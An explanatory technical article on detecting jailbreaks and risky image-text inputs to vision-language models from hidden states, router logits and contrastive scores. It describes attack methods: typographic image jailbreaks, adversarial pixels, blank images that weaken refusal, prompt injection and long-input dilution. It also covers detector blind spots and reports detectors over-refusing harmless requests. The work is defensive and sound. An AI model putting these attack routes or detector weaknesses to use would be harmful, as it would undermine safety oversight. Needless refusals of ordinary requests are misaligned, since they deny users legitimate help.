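# Detecting risky inputs from a multimodal model's hidden states and routing them to safer processing

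## What happens inside a multimodal model between an input and its answer?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is the main kind of multimodal model, a class that also includes models for audio and video. Chat assistants use one when a user asks about a photo they took. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. The training sometimes fails, either by accident or because someone has designed an input to get around it (a jailbreak).

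Hidden-state detection is one defence against risky inputs. Before a vision-language model writes its first word, it computes many internal values, and a small classifier can use some of them to estimate how risky the input is. Based on that estimate, software around the model can let the answer go ahead, refuse, run a slower check, or process the input in some other way. The classifier's accuracy is limited by the information in the values it reads, and that information depends on the model's architecture.

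### From a photograph to the first word

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a plate of food and types "How should I serve this?" The language model at the core of the system processes the question as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the photograph into small patches and computes visual features for each. A third component, called a projector or merger, converts these features into vectors of the length the language model expects.

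The open model family Qwen3-VL, which several safety studies use, has this three-part design. Its merger compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into a single image token (Qwen, 2025). The image tokens then enter the language model's input in the same way as text tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes of the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL. An image can take up hundreds or thousands of tokens, while the question about the food takes fewer than ten. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one 1024×768 picture became 260 tokens in Gemma-3-12B, 770 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 3,120 in Pixtral-12B.

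The language model passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. At every layer, each position has one vector, called its hidden state, which the layer updates. Part of the update is attention, which brings in information from other positions. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, so an input of 800 tokens produces 28,800 hidden states, each several thousand numbers long, and a detector has to choose which of them to use.

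*A Matter of Stages* (2026), a study of the energy and time multimodal models use, divides the work into encoding, prefill and decoding. Encoding extracts the visual features. In prefill, the model processes the image and text together, stores intermediate results for reuse, and generates the first output token. Decoding then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. By the end of prefill, the model has computed a hidden state for every part of the input, before the user sees any of the answer.

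### Why the last position matters

Most of these models use causal masking, which means that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. According to *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), the input usually starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), followed by the image and then the user's question. The hidden states at the image positions therefore don't depend on the question. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in two models in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. When they swapped the prompt after the image for another of equal length, the image states stayed exactly the same at every layer. The image states did change when the prompt was placed before the image.

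A classifier that reads only the image positions may be able to tell spoiled food from fresh, but it has no access to the question. The state at each question token can draw on the image and the question up to that point, but a partial question such as "How should I" doesn't yet request anything. Only the state at the final prompt token can draw on the whole input, and the model also computes the first word of its answer from this position. This token often belongs to the chat template, the formatting that closes the user's turn and opens the model's.

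The final token can draw on the whole input, but it does not necessarily hold a safety judgement at every layer. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested where the judgement is held in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They built pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in one word or one small region of the image, and asked the models whether each input was safe. They then copied hidden states from the safe run into the unsafe run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards "safe". In early layers, the answer moved when they copied the states of the changed word or region. In middle layers, it moved when they copied the states of the text after that point. From a later layer on, copying the final token's state was enough; in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this happened at layer 45 of 64 for the pairs that differ in a word. A detector's designer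 therefore has to choose the layer as well as the position. However, these models were answering an explicit question about safety, and the same sequence may not hold when a model is simply responding to a user.

The argument about image positions has exceptions. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes an open model from Google that uses full attention across image and question, so its image states can depend on the request. Some systems place the image after the request, so the request's states cannot depend on the image. In all these arrangements, the final prompt token can draw on both the image and the request, which makes it the natural place to read them together.

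### How risk enters

The simplest risky input is a dangerous request typed as text, with an incidental image. The harm can also be in the image, as when a mild question accompanies a photograph of drug production.

Attackers can render a harmful instruction as an image of text. The model can still read and follow the instruction, but its refusal training works less reliably. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) compares text and image versions on 100 samples, with safety guidance added to the prompt. The attack success rate, the share of harmful inputs that get a harmful answer, rose from 0% with text to 51.5% with images in LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision, and from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

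Altered pixels are harder for a person to notice. The attacker uses an optimisation procedure to find small changes to an ordinary picture that steer the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes some attacks that push the image's internal representation close to that of harmful content and others that directly raise the probability of a harmful answer. A filter that looks for weapons or written instructions would find neither in the altered picture.

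Joint risk arises when an image and a request are each harmless alone but dangerous together, and it needs no attacker. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of bleach with the question "Should I drink all of this?" In the plate-of-food example from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, the food may be fresh or spoiled, and the user may ask for a description or for advice on serving it. Of the four combinations, only serving the spoiled food is dangerous. A monitor that checks only the picture will block a harmless request to describe the spoiled food. One that checks only the wording will pass the dangerous request, because "How should I serve this?" is the same sentence whether the food is fresh or spoiled.

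A multimodal model can recognise a hazard and still judge the image safe. In experiments by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, three models judged an unsafe image safe in a total of 78 cases. In 61 of those, the model correctly answered a factual question about the hazard, such as whether the traffic light was red, so it had the information but its safety judgement did not reflect it.

### Why an image can weaken refusal

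In 2024, adding a harmless image to a malicious request could undo much of a model's safety training. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious requests, each paired with a benign image that the request does not need. The model answered unsafely in 61.53% of cases, compared with 5.52% when a caption replaced the image and 1.91% when the request was given alone. A blank image still produced a rate of 56.87%, so the image's content mattered little. The gap was narrower on a set of jailbreak prompts gathered mostly from the internet, where the model answered unsafely in 21.52% of cases with an image and 12.73% without.

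The language model inside LLaVA had learned refusal from text before its developers connected it to a vision encoder. When the researchers plotted the hidden state of the last input token, inputs with an image fell in a different region from inputs without one, and refusal behaviour learned in the text region apparently did not carry over. To test this explanation, they estimated the shift that a meaningless image causes in the hidden states and removed it. Unsafe answers on VLSafe fell to 3.15%, which is good evidence that the shift caused at least some of that model's unsafe answers.

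Later findings are also consistent with a refusal mechanism built for text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that switching off neurons tied to text safety was the only intervention that consistently reduced refusal, while switching off their visual counterparts had no systematic effect. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that in successful attacks, the image tokens lie further from the region that the language model uses for unsafe concepts than they do in attacks the model refuses. This second finding is a correlation, though, and might partly reflect how obscure the images were.

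Harmful text was more dangerous than harmful images in a benchmark from January 2026. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. In the text-dominant pairs, the request is harmful and the image is a benign one on a related subject. In the image-dominant pairs, most of the harm is in the image and the question is mild. Averaged over seven families of open models, text-dominant attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time and image-dominant attacks 32.25%.

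This is compatible with the 2024 result, because the text-dominant pairs still contain an image. When Shi and colleagues removed the image in three of the models, attack success fell from 43.78% to 19.14% in English and Chinese and from 47.91% to 28.18% in the other eight languages. The harmful text contributed more to attack success, but the image increased it. The ranking is also less consistent than the averages suggest. In three stronger models, image-dominant risk succeeded more often than text-dominant risk in English and Chinese (25.00% against 17.56%). Some responses to image-dominant inputs may also appear safe only because the model did not understand the input. Röttger and colleagues call such responses "safe by accident" and put 28.5% of the answers from open models in 2024 in this category. For example, when a user showed one model dishwasher tablets and said they planned to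 eat them, the model asked for more context.

The most recent evidence shows that adding an image can make a model either less or more ready to refuse requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a blank image to harmless and harmful requests in 22 model settings (17 open models, some tested with reasoning mode both on and off). The image clearly shifted the model's readiness to refuse in 17 settings, decreasing it in 7 and increasing it in 10. With the image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of the harmful requests, down from 61.8%, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the *harmless* requests, up from 40.0%. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings.

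The hidden state at the last input token is involved here too. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers measured the average change that the blank image makes to that state and added it to text-only requests. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect. The displacement that Liu and colleagues described therefore seems real and fairly common, but its effect on refusal differs from model to model. It also complicates detection, because an image with no content can change the hidden state that detectors read.

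### Reading, scoring and routing

The defence adds four steps to ordinary processing. During prefill, software reads the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and position, often the final prompt token. A probe, which is a small classifier that developers train on hidden states without changing the model, converts *h* into a risk score. In the simplest case the score is *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, which means the probe multiplies each number in *h* by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The software flags the input if *s* reaches a threshold. Flagged inputs then take a different route, such as a refusal, a second check, a rerun on the text alone, an adjusted computation or a less capable model, and the model answers the rest normally.

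Researchers measure such a detector by the shares of risky and harmless inputs it flags. Suppose it scores five risky inputs at 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones at 0.75, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.50, it flags four of the five risky inputs, a true positive rate (or recall) of 80%, and one of the five harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only two risky inputs and recall drops to 40%. Operators often choose a threshold based on the false positive rate they can tolerate. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of scores on a separate set of harmless inputs, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%.

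AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen risky input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The five risky and five harmless inputs form 25 pairs. The risky inputs at 0.95 and 0.85 outscore all five harmless ones, those at 0.70 and 0.60 outscore four each, and the one at 0.30 outscores three. That makes 21 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 halved the recall but did not change the AUROC.

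## How is a classifier trained to read risk from hidden states?

The weights *w* and the constant *b* in a probe's risk score come from labelled examples. Developers label each input in a collection as risky or harmless, run it through prefill once, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. They then fit *w* and *b* to the saved states so that risky inputs score higher than harmless ones. They can reuse these states to try many probes. They choose the threshold using a separate set of labelled inputs.

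### Fitting a probe and setting its threshold

The standard probe is a logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), with *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and a probe has *w* = (1.2, −0.5) and *b* = −1. The score is 1.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.9, which gives a probability of about 0.71 that the input is risky.

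Training compares this probability with the label, using a penalty called cross-entropy: −ln *p* for a risky input and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. If the input above is risky, the penalty is 0.34. If it is harmless, the penalty is 1.24, because the probe gave a high probability to the wrong label. Each training step adjusts every weight to reduce the error, in proportion to the matching number in *h*. For a harmless label and a step size of 0.1, *w* becomes about (1.06, −0.57) and *b* about −1.07, and the probability for the same input drops from 0.71 to 0.62. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in a small training set. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit this.

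There is no agreed rule for choosing the layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used the layer halfway through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used only the last layer of the text model Llama-3.1-8B. Its probes had an F1 score of 99% on one benchmark of harmful text, but 83% and 84% on two others, with the same model and method. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are risky) and reaches 100% only when both are perfect. These probes had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on the same states would need about 4,100. It is unclear from the results whether a linear probe would have done as well.

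The threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted error on their validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. With these weights, their preferred design flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks. When they lowered the weight on missed attacks to 1, the same design flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts and missed 16.71% of attacks.

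### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe at the final prompt token needs only one hidden state. Other probes score every token and combine the scores, and the method of combining them matters a lot for long inputs.

The simplest way to combine the token scores is to take their mean, (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*. Suppose an input contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the software flags any input whose mean is above 0. If the input has 20 tokens, the mean is 2 and the software flags it, but if it has 1,000 tokens, the mean is −0.94 and the software doesn't.

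An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Its score is (*a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ)/(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ), where *v*ⱼ is the risk value of token *j* and the weight *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ) depends on that token's hidden state *h*ⱼ and a learned vector *q*. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the 1,000-token input in the example scores 0.01, just enough to be flagged. Dilution still lowers the score to −0.99 at 100,000 tokens, so attention only raises the input length at which the probe misses the harmful tokens.

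Taking a maximum does prevent it. The maximum can be over single tokens, or over an exponential moving average, *m*ⱼ = 0.5*s*ⱼ + 0.5*m*ⱼ₋₁, which follows the recent scores. In the example, either maximum is about 5 at any length. However, taking a maximum causes more false alarms, because in an input of a million harmless tokens, any one of them could score high by accident.

Kramár and colleagues measured this trade-off in January 2026. They trained probes on short text prompts and tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code and close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the attacks, a harmful request appeared before the code, after it, or just before the last block.

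| Probe design | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

MultiMax takes the highest token value from each of several scoring vectors (heads) and adds these values up. The rolling-window design computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum, but a short harmful passage can still fill a whole window. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their later experiments, which include passing uncertain cases to a language model. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well,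 but took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, because the saved hidden states no longer fit in the processors' memory.

These results are for text only, and the comparison doesn't include a probe at the final prompt token. An image of several thousand tokens paired with a short question could dilute a mean in the same way, but this would have to be tested separately.

### Comparing an input with stored examples

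In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) built a detector for vision-language models. The detector has no weights to fit. It targets jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a prompt or outside content to override the application developer's instructions. The researchers ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, text and images together, through each model and stored the hidden states at the final prompt token.

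The software compares a new input's hidden state at each layer with the stored states and finds the *k* most similar, measured by the angle between the vectors. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that are malicious, and the risk score is the average of the layer scores over a range of layers. For example, if *k* is 5 and three layers have 4, 5 and 3 malicious neighbours, their scores are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. The average is 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.65 the software flags the input.

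Azov and colleagues compared three ways of choosing four settings: *k*, the layer range, the threshold, and whether to compress the states first. In the shared regime, all models use the same settings, with one set for text and another for images. The threshold-only regime changes only the threshold for each model. Full calibration sets all four separately for each model. In each case, they looked for the settings that missed the fewest attacks with a false positive rate of at most 0.1% on validation data. The table gives F1 on test data, with text before the slash and images after it.

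| Model | Shared | Threshold only | Full calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.68 / 0.43 | 0.32 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.98 | not tested |

Gemma-4 is the most encouraging case because it wasn't used to choose the shared settings, yet adjusting just one number for it raised F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98. SmolVLM2 did poorly in every regime, and no threshold met the limit on false alarms for its text inputs.

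That limit also did not reliably hold on new data. When fully calibrated, the Phi-3.5 detector caught all 646 attacks with images but flagged 49 of the 460 harmless inputs, a false positive rate of 10.7% instead of the intended 0.1%. In one small set of harmless images, it flagged 37%. With only the threshold adjusted, the detector caught 630 of the 646 attacks and had no false alarms.

The averages hide failures on particular attacks. The fully calibrated Gemma-3 detector caught 99% of one set of visual prompt injections but missed all 140 in another, which the researchers made by rendering text as images in a style absent from the training data. The Phi-3.5 detector missed none in either set. The image scores may also somewhat overstate how well the method works. More than half of the visual attacks are pictures of typed text, while the harmless images come from visual question-answering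 benchmarks, so a detector could raise its score by recognising the type of picture.

Azov and colleagues also tested averaging hidden states over all positions instead of using only the final prompt token. On text, averaging made the detector unusable, with false positive rates above 80% on both models. On images, it worked worse for Phi-3.5 but slightly better for Gemma-3, where the detector caught 76% of the attacks it had missed entirely with the final token. The final prompt token is a good default, but its hidden state can lose information that is available elsewhere in the input.

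OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to judge the same inputs, reached an F1 of 0.93 over text and images together, against 0.87 for the best fully calibrated version of SALLIE. SALLIE doesn't need to generate text, but it has to store and search its examples. The stored states took 3.3 to 10.7 gigabytes per model, and the search added 0.3 to 1.7 seconds for an input with an image. Compressing each state to 64 numbers cut the search time for Gemma-3 from about a second to under 50 milliseconds, with almost the same accuracy.

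### Reading which experts a model selects

Some large vision-language models are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The router gives each expert a score, called a router logit, and the highest-scoring experts process the token. Yang, Ding and colleagues showed in *Reading, Not Manipulating* (October 2026) that these scores can be used to detect risk.

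The detector feeds the router logits at the final prompt token, taken from every layer that has a router, into a logistic probe. For Qwen3-VL-30B, this probe has only 6,145 parameters. It is closely related to a probe on hidden states because a router normally computes its logits by multiplying the hidden state by a fixed matrix. A weighted sum of router logits is therefore also a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, but with fewer weights to fit.

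Yang and colleagues trained and tested the probe on HoliSafe, a benchmark that labels the image, the request and their combination separately. The names of its five categories give these labels in order, with S for safe and U for unsafe, so SSU means a safe image and a safe request that are unsafe together. The researchers used 1,000 training examples from each category plus 200 ordinary questions about images. The system gave a fixed refusal if the probability of risk reached 0.4, and otherwise the model answered as usual. The table shows the error rate in each category before and after adding the detector. An error is a refusal for SSS and an answer for the other categories.

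| Category | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|
| SSS (all safe) | 3.0% → 5.5% | 3.0% → 12.0% |
| SSU (unsafe only together) | 50.5% → 2.0% | 97.0% → 1.0% |
| SUU (unsafe request) | 15.0% → 0.0% | 74.0% → 0.5% |
| USU (unsafe image) | 84.5% → 14.5% | 93.0% → 13.5% |
| UUU (all unsafe) | 15.0% → 0.0% | 72.0% → 0.0% |
| Average | 33.60% → 4.40% | 67.80% → 5.40% |

The improvement is large, but the average favors systems that refuse often, because four of the five categories are unsafe. A system that refused everything would have an average error of only 20%, lower than either model's without the detector. In ordinary use most inputs are harmless, so the rise in refusals of safe requests from 3% to 12% on Kimi-VL would matter much more. One refused request asked what type of house was in a photo.

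Accuracy also fell on MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with images, from 43.0% to 41.5% on Qwen3-VL and from 43.0% to 37.0% on Kimi-VL. The detector doesn't alter the answers it lets through, so refused questions probably caused the drops, although the models' answers also vary from run to run.

Some of the errors the detector removed were probably not harmful either. Yang and colleagues identified refusals by matching set phrases, so any other reply to an input labelled unsafe counted as a successful attack. One such input asked for a funny caption for a picture of a disabled parking space. Some of the captions drew on stereotypes about disability, but a model could answer that request harmlessly.

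Information about safety does not seem to be unique to the routers. A linear probe on the final-layer hidden states of Qwen3-VL had an AUROC of 0.989 and an average error of 5.3%, compared with 4.4% for the router logits. Most of the gap came from refusals of safe requests, which were 9.5% for the hidden states and 5.5% for the router logits. The information was also spread across layers. Probes on only the early, middle or late layers caught unsafe inputs about equally well, but the early-layer probe refused 14.5% of safe requests, compared with 5.5% for the late-layer probe. Even eight experts per layer were enough for a usable detector.

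### Scoring every position, including the answer

A detector that runs only at the end of prefill cannot react to what the model writes afterwards. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector from the Chinese company Alibaba that can score every position in both the input and the answer.

PGuard reads the hidden states at three layers (20, 24 and 28 in the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B). At each position it combines them into a weighted average, *x* = *g*₁*h*₁ + *g*₂*h*₂ + *g*₃*h*₃. The weights *g* come from scores that a learned vector gives each of the three states, so the layer with the most weight can differ from one token to the next. Small classifiers then estimate the probability of each of 29 kinds of risk, such as weapons or fraud.

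The classifier has three versions. The simplest classifies each position separately. Another keeps several moving averages of earlier states, some short and some long, and uses attention to combine them with the current state. The last uses a gated recurrent unit, a small network with a memory that it updates at every token of the answer.

On eight image-and-text benchmarks, the simplest version averaged an F1 of 0.635 when judging inputs to Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.735 for the recurrent version and 0.741 for the one with moving averages. HiddenDetect, an earlier hidden-state detector running on a different model, averaged 0.638, and Meta's separate safety model Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.474. HiddenDetect beat all three versions on three of the benchmarks. A larger model helped the simplest version most, raising its F1 to 0.798 on Qwen3.5-122B, close to the 0.802 of the version with moving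 averages. For judging inputs, the more complex versions seem to offer less advantage when the underlying model is stronger.

On HoliSafe, one of the eight benchmarks, the version of PGuard with moving averages scored 0.711 with Qwen3.5-9B. The error rates Yang and colleagues report for their router-logit probe on Qwen3-VL imply an F1 of about 0.97 on the same benchmark. The models and the mix of test inputs differ, and the probe was trained on HoliSafe examples, while PGuard's image-and-text training data came from elsewhere.

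PGuard flagged 0.11% to 0.60% of harmless inputs with images and 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text inputs. Each risk category has its own threshold, and the thresholds vary widely. For the recurrent version on Qwen3.5-9B, the threshold for dangerous weapons is 55% for text and 10% for inputs with an image. A detector's "probability" is therefore best treated as a score for ranking inputs of the same kind, not as the actual chance that an input is risky.

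Scoring an answer while the model generates it lets the software stop an unsafe answer early. Of the unsafe answers PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. In speed tests on three models, PGuard increased the wait for the first token by at most 3.6% and the time for each later token by at most 3.1%.

### How much data and access a detector needs

Harmless inputs are easy to collect, but confirmed examples of a rare danger may not be. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on text models with as few as one positive example. The two tasks were recognising spam emails and detecting when a model says something it does not believe.

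With only one to ten positives, probes did better when trained on many negatives than on equal numbers of each class. Using 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 among the five best probes, and using 340 honest answers raised it by 0.055 on the other task. This gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. The researchers gave each positive more weight when training the linear probes so that the negatives would not dominate. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Larger models generally needed fewer examples.

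This suggests that a probe can learn a simple concept that the model already represents clearly from a few dozen positive examples or fewer. Spam is such a concept, and the researchers kept only emails that the model could already classify correctly. Developers of safety detectors have used far more examples. Kramár and colleagues trained on 1,969 attacks and 1,206 harmless prompts, Yang and colleagues on 4,000 unsafe inputs, and Azov and colleagues on about 20,000. Lin and colleagues used 228,592 text samples and 98,247 samples with images, including harmless ones, to cover 29 categories.

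The variety of the training examples can matter more than their number. When Yang and colleagues removed the examples that paired an unsafe image with a safe request, the error rate on such inputs rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, although 3,000 other unsafe examples remained. Removing examples in which the image and request are unsafe only in combination raised the error rate on that type of input from 2% to 32%. A developer who wants to detect this joint risk should therefore include examples of it in training.

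All these methods need access to the model's internal values. A company can build a detector into its own closed model, as Google did with Gemini, and anyone can add one to an open model they run themselves, but a customer who receives only text through an online service cannot. Azov and colleagues suggest that such a customer could first run inputs through a small open model and read its hidden states, but they did not test this. A detector also works only with the model it was built for, because the numbers in a hidden state mean different things in different models. SALLIE needs a new set of stored states for each model, and PGuard needs retraining even when the new model is from the same family.

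## Can a detector recognise attacks that were absent from its training data?

Attackers keep inventing new types of attack, and a detector trained on known attacks may miss them because it has learned the format of its examples rather than what makes them harmful. A detector can instead be trained on harmless inputs alone and flag anything that looks different, but it then tends to flag unusual harmless inputs too. Four detectors from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid both problems.

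### Why novelty is a poor measure of malice

A classifier trained on known attacks may learn only to flag pictures of typed text, as SALLIE may have done. Such a classifier would miss a harmful request that comes with an ordinary photograph, and it would flag a picture of a typed shopping list.

Extra training on labelled examples can make a detector worse on a new attack. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GradSafe, which reads gradients (the changes that training would make to a model's weights) instead of hidden states. On Qwen2.5-VL, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.91 against JOOD, an attack that transforms inputs into unusual forms. After the researchers adapted GradSafe using labelled conversations between users and an AI, its AUROC on JOOD fell to 0.36, which is worse than guessing, but stayed above 0.95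 on the other four attacks. The same adaptation helped on another model, CogVLM, where the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

JailDAM, an earlier detector, uses an autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one should reconstruct inputs similar to its training data well and attacks badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a risk score.

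*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with harmless inputs of a new kind. When the harmless test inputs came from the same dataset as the training data, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.91, and 95% of the inputs it flagged were malicious. When questions about medical images and ordinary text instructions were added, AUROC fell to 0.71, and only 57% of flagged inputs were malicious. JailDAM treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. The average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, but it was slightly higher for the medical images (0.166) than for attacks (0.158).

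A novelty detector estimates *p*(*x* | harmless), which is how common an input *x* is among harmless inputs. The chance that *x* is malicious depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | malicious) / *p*(*x* | harmless). A medical scan may be rare among the harmless training examples, but it is even rarer among attacks, so a novelty detector may flag it even though this ratio is low.

### Measuring the distance to both kinds of example

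Hua and colleagues propose Representational Contrastive Scoring, which approximates this ratio with examples of both kinds. It reads the hidden state at the final prompt token in a middle layer. They chose the layer using pairs of almost identical requests, such as how to "snipe" a bargain on a shopping site and how to snipe a person there. This kept differences in topic and style from influencing the choice.

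A small network then compresses the hidden state into a vector *z* of 256 numbers. Training moves the vectors of examples from the same dataset closer together and those from different datasets further apart. It also moves the centre of the harmless examples away from the centre of the malicious ones.

One version of the method describes each training dataset *d* by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how widely the examples spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far *z* is from the mean relative to that spread:

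*D*(*z*, *d*) = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

The risk score is the distance to the nearest harmless dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

*s*(*z*) = min *D*(*z*, harmless) − min *D*(*z*, malicious)

If *z* were a single number, the Mahalanobis distance would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose harmless examples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and malicious ones a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack at 9 is 4.5 standard deviations from the harmless mean and 1 from the malicious mean, so its contrastive score is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. A medical scan at −10 is 5 standard deviations from the harmless mean and 20 from the malicious mean, so its score is 5 − 20 = −15. The contrastive score correctly ranks the attack as riskier, whereas a novelty detector would rank the scan as riskier because it is farther from the harmless mean.

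The other version makes no assumption about the shape of each dataset. It scales every vector to length 1 and compares the distances to the *k*-th nearest example of each kind, with *k* set to 50:

*s*(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*ₖ(harmless)‖ − ‖*z* − *z*ₖ(malicious)‖

Hua and colleagues trained both versions on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious inputs and tested them on other datasets. The malicious training examples included two attack types from the JailbreakV-28K collection. The test included a third type, FigStep, which hides a harmful instruction in a picture of typed text. The harmless test inputs were also new and included photographs taken by blind people, which are often blurred or badly framed. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.6. Those for the two contrastive versions are averages over 20 runs.

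| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM plus an autoencoder for malicious inputs | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbours | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

Adding a second autoencoder to JailDAM accounts for much of the improvement, which supports the argument for comparing the two kinds of example. The false positive rate still averaged between 10% and 25% across three models and the best layers in each, which is far too high for ordinary use. It also varied a lot between runs, probably because the compressing network has about a million parameters and only 2,000 training examples.

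The contrastive score can also miss an attack that is unlike the known ones. In the one-number example, a new attack at −10 would score −15, the same as the scan. Hua and colleagues found this problem with multi-turn attacks, in which a user begins with innocent requests and gradually escalates. Both versions failed to detect these attacks without training examples, but improved greatly with five to ten examples.

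### Looking for words of refusal

A model may show internal signs of refusing an unfamiliar attack even when it answers. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a detector that looks for these signs and has no weights to fit. They collected words that models often use to refuse harmful requests, then added related words they found by translating hidden states into vocabulary. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal", "warning" and "deadly", so it covers danger as well as refusal.

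A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. HiddenDetect does the same with the final token's hidden state at each layer *l*, producing a vector of word scores *v*. It compares this with a refusal vector *r*, which has a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other word, using cosine similarity:

*F*ₗ = (*v* · *r*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*r*‖)

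For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "sorry", "illegal", "cake" and "oven", so that *r* = (1, 1, 0, 0). A harmful request that produces the scores (3, 2, 1, 0) has a similarity to *r* of 0.94, while a recipe request that produces (0, 1, 3, 2) has a similarity of 0.19.

The researchers chose the layers with six harmless and six harmful prompts. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where this gap was wider than in the model's final layer. For LLaVA-1.6, that range was layers 16 to 29. The risk score is the area under the curve of *F* over that range. Using all layers instead lowered AUROC on FigStep images from 0.83 to 0.64.

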